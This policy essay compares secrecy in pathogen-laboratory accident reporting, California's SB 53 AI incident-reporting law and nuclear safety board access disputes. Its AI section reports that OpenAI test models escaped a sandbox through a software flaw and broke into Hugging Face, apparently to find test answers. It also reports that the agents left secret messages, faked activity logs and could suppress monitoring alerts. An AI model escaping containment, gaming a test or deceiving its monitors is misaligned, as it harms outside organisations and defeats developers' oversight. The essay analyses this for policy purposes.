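The seven might simply have had fewer accidents. They had three laboratories each on average, compared with nine at the institutions that had reported something, and three of the seven worked at no higher than level 2. But the survey was poorly suited to finding concealment. The office asking the questions can fine laboratories for failing to report, so an institution that had hidden an accident had a strong reason to deny it. The inspector general did not check the answers independently and noted that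 they could not be generalised to other institutions.

The answers are more useful on what might discourage reporting, because a laboratory can mention a fear without admitting to anything. Ten of the 21 named an actual or possible obstacle. Eight mentioned fear of the consequences, including five that cited punishment and four that cited damage to their reputation. Three said the process was burdensome. Eleven suggested making reporting non-punitive, or ensuring that staff knew it was. One complained that the programme's attitude seemed to be "guilty first".

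The inspector general's list of obstacles does not include secrecy. Fear for reputation is, if anything, a reason to think that secrecy helps reporting. The replies include requests for more openness, and some institutions wanted the programme to share lessons from past incidents, but they did not say they would need to see other laboratories' names.

Some people in the field think the form itself discourages laboratories from reporting accidents. One institution told the inspector general that putting releases on the same form as thefts and losses suggests illegal activity. Kanabrocki, a biosafety expert, made a similar point in *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*, an article about the 2004–2010 figures from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. He said that occasional exposures are inevitable and unlike theft, and that treating them as a matter of workers'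 health could encourage laboratories to report them.

Failed attempts to kill pathogens provide stronger evidence of missing reports. Laboratories often kill a pathogen before sending it to colleagues who lack the facilities to handle it alive, and sometimes the pathogen survives. The programme knew of 10 such incidents from 2003 to 2015, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified another 11. Some of these accidents happened in government laboratories, including two in 2014 that the programme did not refer for investigation, though it had referred similar cases elsewhere.

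This gap came from the reporting forms rather than from secrecy. The programme could receive a report and still not count the incident correctly, because the forms had no question about whether it involved a failure to kill a pathogen. Some of the 11 may have been missing only from the programme's tally, so the figures do not show that laboratories concealed that many accidents.

Vague definitions have also kept exposures out of the reports. At Texas A&M, the dispute over Q fever was about whether raised antibodies in a worker's blood counted as an exposure. The university at first reported such results, but then began to doubt that the workers had been infected there. One had worked in a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another said their antibody levels had always been high. The university told the programme that it would report only if symptoms appeared.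 Federal officials said that waiting for symptoms would break the rules.

The experts didn't agree on a threshold either. The health department said a worker's antibodies should reach at least four times their normal level before counting as an exposure. GAO found no scientific support for that figure and thought any rise called for investigation. Programme officials issued guidance in January 2008, but GAO thought it still didn't tell laboratories clearly enough what to do next. A laboratory that doesn't report such cases may be acting in its own interest or may honestly have read the rule differently.

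Poor reporting also seems to be older than the 2002 secrecy rule. Seven months after the anthrax letters of 2001, Army inspectors found that the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick had not adequately reported exposures to dangerous bacteria. They also found lax safety procedures and undertrained junior staff supervising safety. The later rule could still have had an effect, since this is only one military laboratory and the Army had its own secrecy.

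The best test would compare institutions that do similar work under different disclosure laws, such as state and private universities. The inspector general's survey allows only a rough comparison because it covered so few laboratories. Five of its six state and local government laboratories had reported at least one incident, but so had all three private non-profit institutions, and state laws are less likely to open their records to the public. Only one of the four federal laboratories had reported any. The programme has enough data for a proper comparison that accounts for the amount and type of work at each laboratory. Outside researchers can't make that comparison because the secrecy rule prevents them from seeing which laboratories filed the reports.

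## Confidential incident reports under AI laws

California has required AI companies to report their most serious accidents to the state since 1 January 2026. The state can withhold those reports from the public, much as federal agencies must withhold laboratories' accident notices. So far the state has probably had little to withhold, because the law covers very few accidents. In July 2026, models being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's servers. A state official later said that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

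### What a company must report in California

California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

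The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident". This includes accessing, copying or altering a model's weights without authorisation, or losing control of a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

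The remaining kind of incident a company must report is a model deceiving it to get round the company's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a spy copied a model's weights and took them abroad, the company would therefore not have to report it under this law unless someone was hurt. A laboratory, by contrast, must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent, even if it harms nobody. The bill's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also covers the theft of weights if it damages property or causes its loss.

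The company must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and every type except deception requires harm to have happened. If a model escapes and could kill people but hasn't yet hurt anyone, the company has to report it within 24 hours only if the escape also meets the test for deception.

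The report can be very short. It includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company may add information later but doesn't have to, whereas a laboratory must send a longer account within seven days.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of an attack could tell the state even if the developer did not. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Both groups use the same online portal, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes these submissions as confidential.

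A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

### What the state withholds

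Section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. It also exempts employees' reports of danger and large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which they normally send every three months. The governor signed the act containing this section in September 2025.

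| | Select agent law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that organisations must report | Any theft, loss or release | Four kinds, three of which require harm |
| What the government may withhold | The whole accident notice | The whole incident report |
| From whom | People making requests to federal agencies | People making requests to state agencies |
| Access for legislators | The secrecy rule does not apply to Congress | A yearly summary, and single reports if officials send them |
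| Time limit on secrecy | None | None |
| Finding that release would do harm | Not needed for accident notices, but needed for inspection reports | Not needed |
| Published figures | Yearly totals | Yearly anonymised totals, first due in January 2027 |

The select agent clause, 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), forbids federal agencies to release a notice. But California's Office of Emergency Services could probably release a report, because an exemption from the state's records law generally lets an agency refuse a request without forbidding it to publish. The office seems unlikely to do so after inviting companies to submit reports in confidence.

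California's rule restricts legislators more. The office or the attorney general "may" send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Treating trade secrets like national security makes it easier to withhold an embarrassing report. Officials have no matching duty to consider what the recipients could learn from it. The list of recipients also leaves out other developers, who could check whether they had the same problem.

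The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify any limit on public access to records. The one-sentence justification in SB 53 is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This judgement covers all reports in advance, so officials need not show that any particular report would be dangerous. Concern about the response is a reason to withhold a report only until the response is over.

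The same law is stricter about other documents. Large developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must publish a report on each new model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Legislature could have applied a similar rule to incident reports.

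### Why totals protect less when there are few companies

The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

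The select agent programme's totals can be informative without exposing anyone, because they cover 230 registered institutions. Far fewer companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, mentions a safety index that rates nine leading AI companies. Some of the nine may fall outside the law, but the number is good enough for an illustration.

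A summary of an accident might include a detail that is true of one organisation in ten, such as the kind of test that was running. Besides the organisation that had the accident, that detail would fit an average of about 23 others among 230 laboratories, but fewer than one other among nine AI developers. If the summary adds a second, unrelated detail that is equally rare, the averages fall to about two other laboratories and 0.08 other developers, so a reader can almost always tell which developer had the accident.

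The office can avoid this by removing the details, but that would leave little more than a count of incidents. With so few companies, people can still learn something from the count. If the state counted three incidents, a developer that had reported two of them would know that its competitors had reported only one. Outsiders can do the same subtraction if a company has already announced its own incidents. Among laboratories, only those at level 4 are few enough to have this problem.

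Adding reports from other states would not help, because mostly the same companies would file them. Covering several years in one summary would help a little, but readers would learn of the accidents later.

Requiring companies to report less serious incidents as well would help more. A table of 200 escapes and near misses, sorted by cause, could show that test environments most often fail at the service that downloads software, without describing any single event. California's threshold is so high that there may be only one or two reports to count, too few for such a table. This is another reason to lower the threshold, besides what officials could learn from the additional reports.

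### New York, Illinois, Europe and the federal government

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, credits the California law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed Senate Bill 315. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) describes both states' laws as similar to California's, so both are likely to have the same problem with small numbers.

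The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. Companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

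A company that follows the code would therefore probably report stolen weights even if the theft hurt nobody. But the public would not necessarily learn more than in California, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, public security and national security when they handle information companies send them.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation. An executive order can't repeal a state law on its own. SB 53 remains in force except where federal law overrides it, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

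SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict as the state's. A company that follows the approved rule no longer has to report under the state rule, and the federal rule need not require any report to California. The state could then know less about its companies than it does now, and federal records law would determine what the public could see.

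### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in a closed test environment. The only way out was a service that fetched software from public sources. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

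Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attacker was its own AI, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

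The public learned about the attack because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and disclosed it. If the models had attacked a less watchful company, OpenAI might have discovered the escape from its own records, but nobody outside OpenAI would have had a reason to ask about it. To its credit, OpenAI identified itself as the source within days, though by then Hugging Face had published a description of the attack and was looking for whoever was responsible.

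In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups published their own investigation. A later section examines the limits of that investigation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents were linked to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau.

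### Which duties applied

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

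The case against a duty to report is weaker if the models deceived OpenAI. According to Mission Local's account of the outside investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

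Someone could therefore argue that the faked logs were deception outside the excluded kind of test. They would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An agent that conceals its actions while attacking a company may well increase that risk materially, but the law gives no method for measuring the increase. Snow gave his opinion roughly two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs.

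Even if the law had covered the attack, the state would have learned little that the public didn't already know. OpenAI could hardly have discovered its role before mid-July, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen around the end of the month, after the company's announcement. With a shorter deadline, the state could have learned of the attack only a few days earlier. A duty to report warning signs might have helped more, because it could have prompted questions about the May activity before the July attack.

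OpenAI may have been required to report the attack to the EU. The AI Act's duties concern models on the European market, so they would not cover the unreleased model involved in the attack, but they might cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. Hugging Face said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, and lawyers could disagree about whether that was serious harm. New York's law was not yet in force. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an AI attack can be legally required to tell the public about it even when the company whose model carried it out is not.

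The state obtained much more information by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

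No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its response had been "extensive and transparent" and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page without permission. But if the count is right, the public did not know about more than fifty incidents even after the Hugging Face attack had made such incidents front-page news.

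Nobody can easily tell whether other companies have had as many. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no company has filed a report, that could mean none has had a qualifying incident or some have ignored the law, and people outside the Office of Emergency Services cannot check which.

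### The developers' case for confidentiality

A precise account of how a model escaped can help someone steal model weights. An intruder trying to take weights out of OpenAI's network would need much the same things as the models did, including a software flaw, a way to move between machines and a machine connected to the internet. A full report published on the day OpenAI understood the attack could have shown spies a route that was still open. Safety and security conflict here because the details that would help another developer fix its own network would also help a thief.

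That argument is strongest before the company has fixed the flaw, and it applies only to the technical details. The date of an incident, the number of agents involved, the victim's name and the damage would rarely help anyone steal weights. OpenAI published an outline of the escape on 21 July, presumably because it judged that this would not help a thief much.

Developers can also argue that publicity discourages honesty. In the earlier model of a laboratory's choice, secrecy makes an organisation more willing to admit an accident if it doesn't also make concealment much safer. AI developers have some reason to worry that what they disclose will be used against them. Bonta's complaint cites a report from OpenAI that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research paper showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might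 conclude that the company should publish less.

But confidentiality under SB 53 does little to ease this fear of lawsuits, because it keeps reports from the public but not from the state. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to other agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. The law does not exempt companies from penalties if they report promptly. If fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet, they need limited protection from penalties, as pilots have, more than they need secrecy.

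Publicity may still affect a company's customers and investors, and that puts more pressure on companies that disclose incidents. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed escapes as of July. The others looked safer because they had said nothing. If every company had to report to the state in confidence, officials could at least compare them without bringing bad publicity to the most open one.

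### The case for publishing

The best evidence for publication comes from Anthropic. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy there, told legislators that the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of the OpenAI incident. Her account is in CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The company found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models had got into real organisations' systems. It stopped the testing, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

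Another developer's public announcement led Anthropic to find three accidents it had missed, and three organisations learned that an AI had broken into their systems. A confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would not have had this effect unless officials had warned the other companies, which SB 53 does not require. This is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, however, and it might eventually have found the accidents without the announcement.

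A private warning among developers could have prompted the same search. It would reach people who know what to look for and reveal less to thieves. But it would not reach smaller companies that build their own test environments, or the organisations that agents might attack, and someone would have to decide that the incident was worth passing on.

Publication also lets outsiders see whether the rules work. Ziosi describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks, because governments may adopt bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The Legislature's findings in the bill call for giving "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The public gets such information from the frameworks and model reports that companies write about their precautions, but almost none from the incident reports, which would show whether those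 precautions had failed.

The case for confidentiality supports withholding some technical details until the company has fixed the problem, but not withholding every report in full, indefinitely, without asking whether its release would do harm. The case for publication gives good reason to disclose that an incident happened and roughly how, but it doesn't show that outsiders need the company's network diagrams.

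Politicians have focused on the threshold and deadline for reporting. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, including behaviour that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

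In November, an expert panel recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents and do so within 48 hours, and that the law protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). A few days later, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

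The recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio lists include no change to the records exemption. If the Legislature adopted them, the state would learn of many more accidents, and sooner, but the public would still depend on the yearly summary, on companies that choose to disclose accidents and on victims that notice them.

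## Inspectors of pathogen laboratories and nuclear weapons sites

When the public cannot read accident reports, it has to rely on inspectors who can. Inspectors need to be independent, meaning they do not answer to the organisation they inspect or share its interests, and they need access to its buildings, records and staff. Security is a direct reason to limit access, because anyone admitted to a site could steal something or reveal what they saw there. It is a much weaker reason to limit independence, since a government can vet inspectors whoever employs them.

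GAO applied both tests in its 2017 review of the Federal Select Agent Program. It said an overseer should be "structurally distinct and separate" from the organisations it oversees, and should have the access and working knowledge to check whether they follow the rules. It also looked for technical expertise, openness towards the people most affected, and enforcement powers. GAO had used the same list for nuclear safety and for oil and gas, where accidents are rare but can do great harm.

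US regulators can inspect any registered pathogen laboratory, but they are not fully independent of some of them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews safety at US nuclear weapons sites and is separate from the department that owns them. But in 2026, that department stopped showing the board some of what it used to see.

### Regulators with laboratories of their own

The two departments that run the Federal Select Agent Program also own laboratories that it regulates. The CDC runs the health department's part of the programme and has high-containment laboratories of its own. A CDC inspector who suspended a CDC laboratory would stop the work of colleagues and embarrass their shared employer.

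GAO concluded that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The programme had some ways of reducing conflicts of interest, but it had not assessed whether they worked or how much risk its structure created. GAO recommended that it assess both, and both departments agreed. One safeguard is for each department to inspect the other's laboratories, although officials who run a programme together may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

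The problem affects a minority of laboratories. Most registered institutions, such as state universities and drug companies, are not federal and do not share an employer with their inspectors. Some of the federal ones belong to other departments, such as Defense.

Several accidents in 2014 happened inside the health department itself. In June the CDC discovered that one of its laboratories had sent anthrax bacteria to other CDC laboratories without reliably killing them first, which may have exposed dozens of workers. In July it disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to an agriculture department laboratory. The same month, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus.

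Both of the 2014 failures to kill pathogens that the programme did not refer for investigation happened at government laboratories. This gives some reason to think that the programme treated federal laboratories gently, but two cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

Making inspectors more independent would not have prevented all of these accidents. Nobody had declared the smallpox vials, so an inspector had no reason to look for them. GAO also describes two long-running failures at laboratories that neither the health department nor the agriculture department owned. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had been sending a toxic form of ricin to one of its training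 centres since 2011.

Although the inspectors in those two cases were structurally independent, they missed the problem for years, possibly because they were checking the wrong things. Some experts and laboratory representatives told GAO that inspections might not target the most dangerous activities, partly because the programme had never formally assessed which activities those were.

American inspectors' lack of independence from federal laboratories does not help prevent theft, so it is not a case of security working against safety. In Great Britain, an independent government agency for health and safety oversees pathogen laboratories. Moving American inspectors to such an agency would not increase the number of people who enter the laboratories, and the agency could require the same background checks. The US arrangement probably has more to do with history than with security. Terrorist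 attacks prompted American regulation, while accidents prompted the British and Canadian systems, which focus on safety and cover all potentially hazardous pathogens.

### What other outsiders can review

Scientists, local committees and journalists can be more independent than federal inspectors, but they see much less. An outside scientist can read a laboratory's papers and question its methods, but would have to pass a security risk assessment, like any employee, to work with the agents. This requirement limits outside review only slightly, because a reviewer can learn a lot from training records and accident reports without handling the agents.

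National Institutes of Health guidelines require institutions that receive the agency's funding for genetic engineering research to have a biosafety committee. The committee reviews planned experiments and must include at least two members from outside the institution. The public can get its minutes on request. But most members are colleagues of the researchers, and the committee may hear little about how an experiment went after approving it. The guidelines do not always cover work that involves no genetic engineering.

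Journalists mostly depend on the records laws and redacted federal files already described. They can often show that an accident happened, and in states with strong records laws they can sometimes show where.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until the White House science office had written a stricter policy. It also called for a public source of information about such research, with limits to protect national security and intellectual property. The order mainly concerns which experiments the government will fund. It left the select agent law in force and did not move inspections to a separate agency.

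### A board that can recommend but not regulate

The Energy Department owns the plants and laboratories that make and maintain US nuclear weapons. It hires contractors to run them and regulates their nuclear safety itself. Sosson, a senior official at the department, writes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) that Congress created the board in September 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

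The Board does not report to anyone in the Energy Department. The president appoints its five members, and it has about 130 employees, according to *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a page by SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The Board oversees safety at ten active sites, including Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

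The Board reviews safety standards, investigates dangerous events and practices, and makes recommendations to the Energy Secretary. It cannot fine a contractor or close a building. The Secretary must respond to a recommendation but may reject it. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about Savannah River's facilities for tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. The Board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements there, but it did not receive the one due in April 2026.

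Losing information harms the Board more than it would harm a regulator, because the Board can only persuade. Select agent inspectors can threaten the registration of a laboratory that refuses to show them a document, whereas the Board can ask again or complain to Congress. The Board also has to learn about a hazard before the department has spent money on a design and become reluctant to change it.

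The law therefore requires the Secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that it considers necessary. What these sites hold is at least as sensitive as anything in a pathogen laboratory, so the arrangement is a useful test of whether outsiders can review a heavily guarded organisation.

### Order 140.1 and Congress's response

In 1996 the Energy Department worked with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to write the first version of a manual on how department staff should deal with the Board. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the Board because it considered the order an internal document, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

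The Board's chairman objected that the order improperly limited the Board's access to information, staff and facilities, and claimed to exempt workers on the sites from its oversight. The exemption could have removed some of the Board's most important work. In 2012, for example, the Board recommended that the department decontaminate a building at Savannah River because a fire there could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the annual limit. ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that such recommendations could now fall outside the Board's scope.

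Board staff said the effects began immediately. At a hearing in August 2018, they testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including documents about safety problems at Los Alamos's plutonium facility and details of a worker's complaint there, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

Dan Brouillette, then the department's Deputy Secretary, defended the order at the hearing by saying that the old manual was out of date and had made it unclear which responsibilities belonged to the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and which to its outside advisers. Officials later added that the order directed the department's own staff, not the Board's, and did not hinder the Board's work.

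GAO disagreed. It found that the order restricted access in ways the 1988 law did not and departed from long-standing practice on Board staff attending certain meetings at Pantex. In its explanation, the department did not suggest that Board staff had made the sites easier to steal from or spy on.

In December 2019, before GAO reported, Congress used the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year to state that the Board's mission includes the health and safety of employees and contractors, and to limit when the Secretary may refuse access. As the Board reads the amended law, the Secretary may refuse access to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties, but may not overrule the Board's judgment about what it needs. The amendments also prohibit the Board from publishing legally protected information, including records of internal deliberations.

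These terms address the security problem fairly directly. Requiring a clearance reduces the chance that a spy gets in, tying access to a person's duties limits what each person can learn, and banning publication keeps drafts and secrets from spreading. The department issued a revised order in June 2020. GAO reported that Board officials still worried about the Secretary's remaining power to refuse access, which the department could interpret broadly, and GAO recommended a written agreement.

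The two agencies signed an agreement in February 2022. The department did not refuse any of the Board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade publication. Summers (2025), then the Board's acting chairman, told Congress that the department had not refused any in the first half of 2025 either.

### The denials of 2026

Relations worsened again in late 2025. In its January report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) said that the Secretary had not formally denied anything in the previous six months but that responses were coming late. At the end of January the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's weapons agency, stopped sending the Board regular reports from its Nevada site and did not tell the Board's staff. In February it cut off the staff's access to the site's databases.

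On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent field managers a memorandum on dealing with the Board. They told staff not to give the Board drafts of safety standards or information about internal deliberations. If a request might fall outside the Board's authority, or if employees were unsure, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers. This made refusing the safe choice for employees with doubts, who would previously have had little reason to refuse.

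Board staff met the Nevada office's general counsel on 16 April to discuss the denials, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April, DNFSB (2026) listed 12 requests from its staff that NNSA or the wider department had not met. The Board attached the memorandum, set out its legal objections to it, and asked for a reply within 30 days.

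Wright had not replied by 10 July. In its report to Congress that day, DNFSB (2026) called its difficulties the most significant in its history and counted eight explicit denials. *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) reported that the department did not immediately comment when asked. On 23 November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

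The table lists the eight denials and the department's reasons, as the Board reported them. The last two concern subcritical experiments, in which scientists in Nevada use explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

| What the department refused | The reason it gave | What a thief or spy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to a regular NNSA call on safety and operations | The call is for NNSA and its contractors | Probably little beyond the slides, which NNSA sent to the Board |
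| Full reports from managers at the Nevada site | Parts concern facilities outside the Board's remit | What is happening across the site |
| The full schedule of safety analyses in Nevada | The same | Which work is coming up |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | They contain deliberations | Current problems at the plant |
| Meetings on which infrastructure to upgrade | No decisions yet, and mostly about other facilities | Which buildings and systems are in poor condition |
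| Reviews supporting permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | Internal use only | Possibly how Pantex stores weapons material |
| Meetings planning subcritical experiments | An "internal review" decided against it | Dates and details of weapons research |
| The schedule of those experiments | It goes beyond the Board's mission | Dates of weapons research |

None of the stated reasons is about theft, espionage or a missing clearance. The reason for withholding the experiment schedule is closest to a security reason, because the law lets the Secretary refuse information to people who do not need it for their duties. But the Board's staff received these schedules until February 2025, and they use them to plan reviews of dangerous work.

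Some of the documents would be valuable to a spy, but so would much else that the department shares with cleared outsiders, including its contractors. To show that it is withholding a document for security reasons, the department would need to explain why the Board's staff are a greater risk than the other people who receive it.

### The department's reasons

McConnell and Sosson mentioned the department's "physical and informational security obligations" but did not say how the Board had put them at risk. They did not accuse the Board's staff of leaking or mishandling anything. Most of the memorandum concerns who has authority over the sites, what counts as a draft, which buildings the Board may review, and the safety of the weapons.

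The argument about authority has some merit on safety grounds. If a visiting Board engineer tells a technician to stop halfway through a procedure, and the contractor has said to continue, the confusion could cause an accident. The memorandum therefore allows field offices to disregard such instructions. This is a reason to stop Board staff from giving orders, but it does not justify withholding reports, because an engineer who reads a report is not directing anyone's work.

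The department can argue that officials working on drafts need to exchange unfinished ideas in private. They may write more cautiously, or avoid writing things down, if an outside agency could later cite a rejected option against them. The Board would also become less independent if it helped write rules that it later reviewed.

The Board answers that Congress settled the matter in 2019, since a ban on publishing deliberative information makes sense only if the Board can receive it. The Board's advice can also be useless if a draft reaches it late. In December 2025 its staff asked for a list of regulations the department was considering letting expire. The department never sent the list, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations.

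Withholding drafts matters more than usual because the department is rewriting its safety rules. The Board's staff also asked for draft changes to the department's radiation protection rule and for a memorandum about dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Neither had arrived by the time of the April letter, although a draft rule about radiation doses would be of very little use to a thief. Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) says that the department is re-examining up to 80 of its orders. The group campaigns against the weapons programme's expansion, and its director predicts that accidents are certain to follow, though he cannot know that.

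The department is right that the Board has no authority over facilities unconnected with nuclear defence work, even though they share sites with those it oversees. The disagreement is about who decides what information is relevant. If NNSA removes everything about a neighbouring building, the Board's staff cannot check whether a fire there could spread to a building they do oversee. If the Board decides, it might demand many irrelevant documents. The law refers to what "the Board considers necessary", which seems to favour the Board.

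To withhold information about the weapons themselves, the memorandum relies on a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, although security would be the most natural reason. The next sentence of the law, however, gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The Board accepts that it does not oversee weapon design, but says it does oversee how workers assemble and dismantle weapons.

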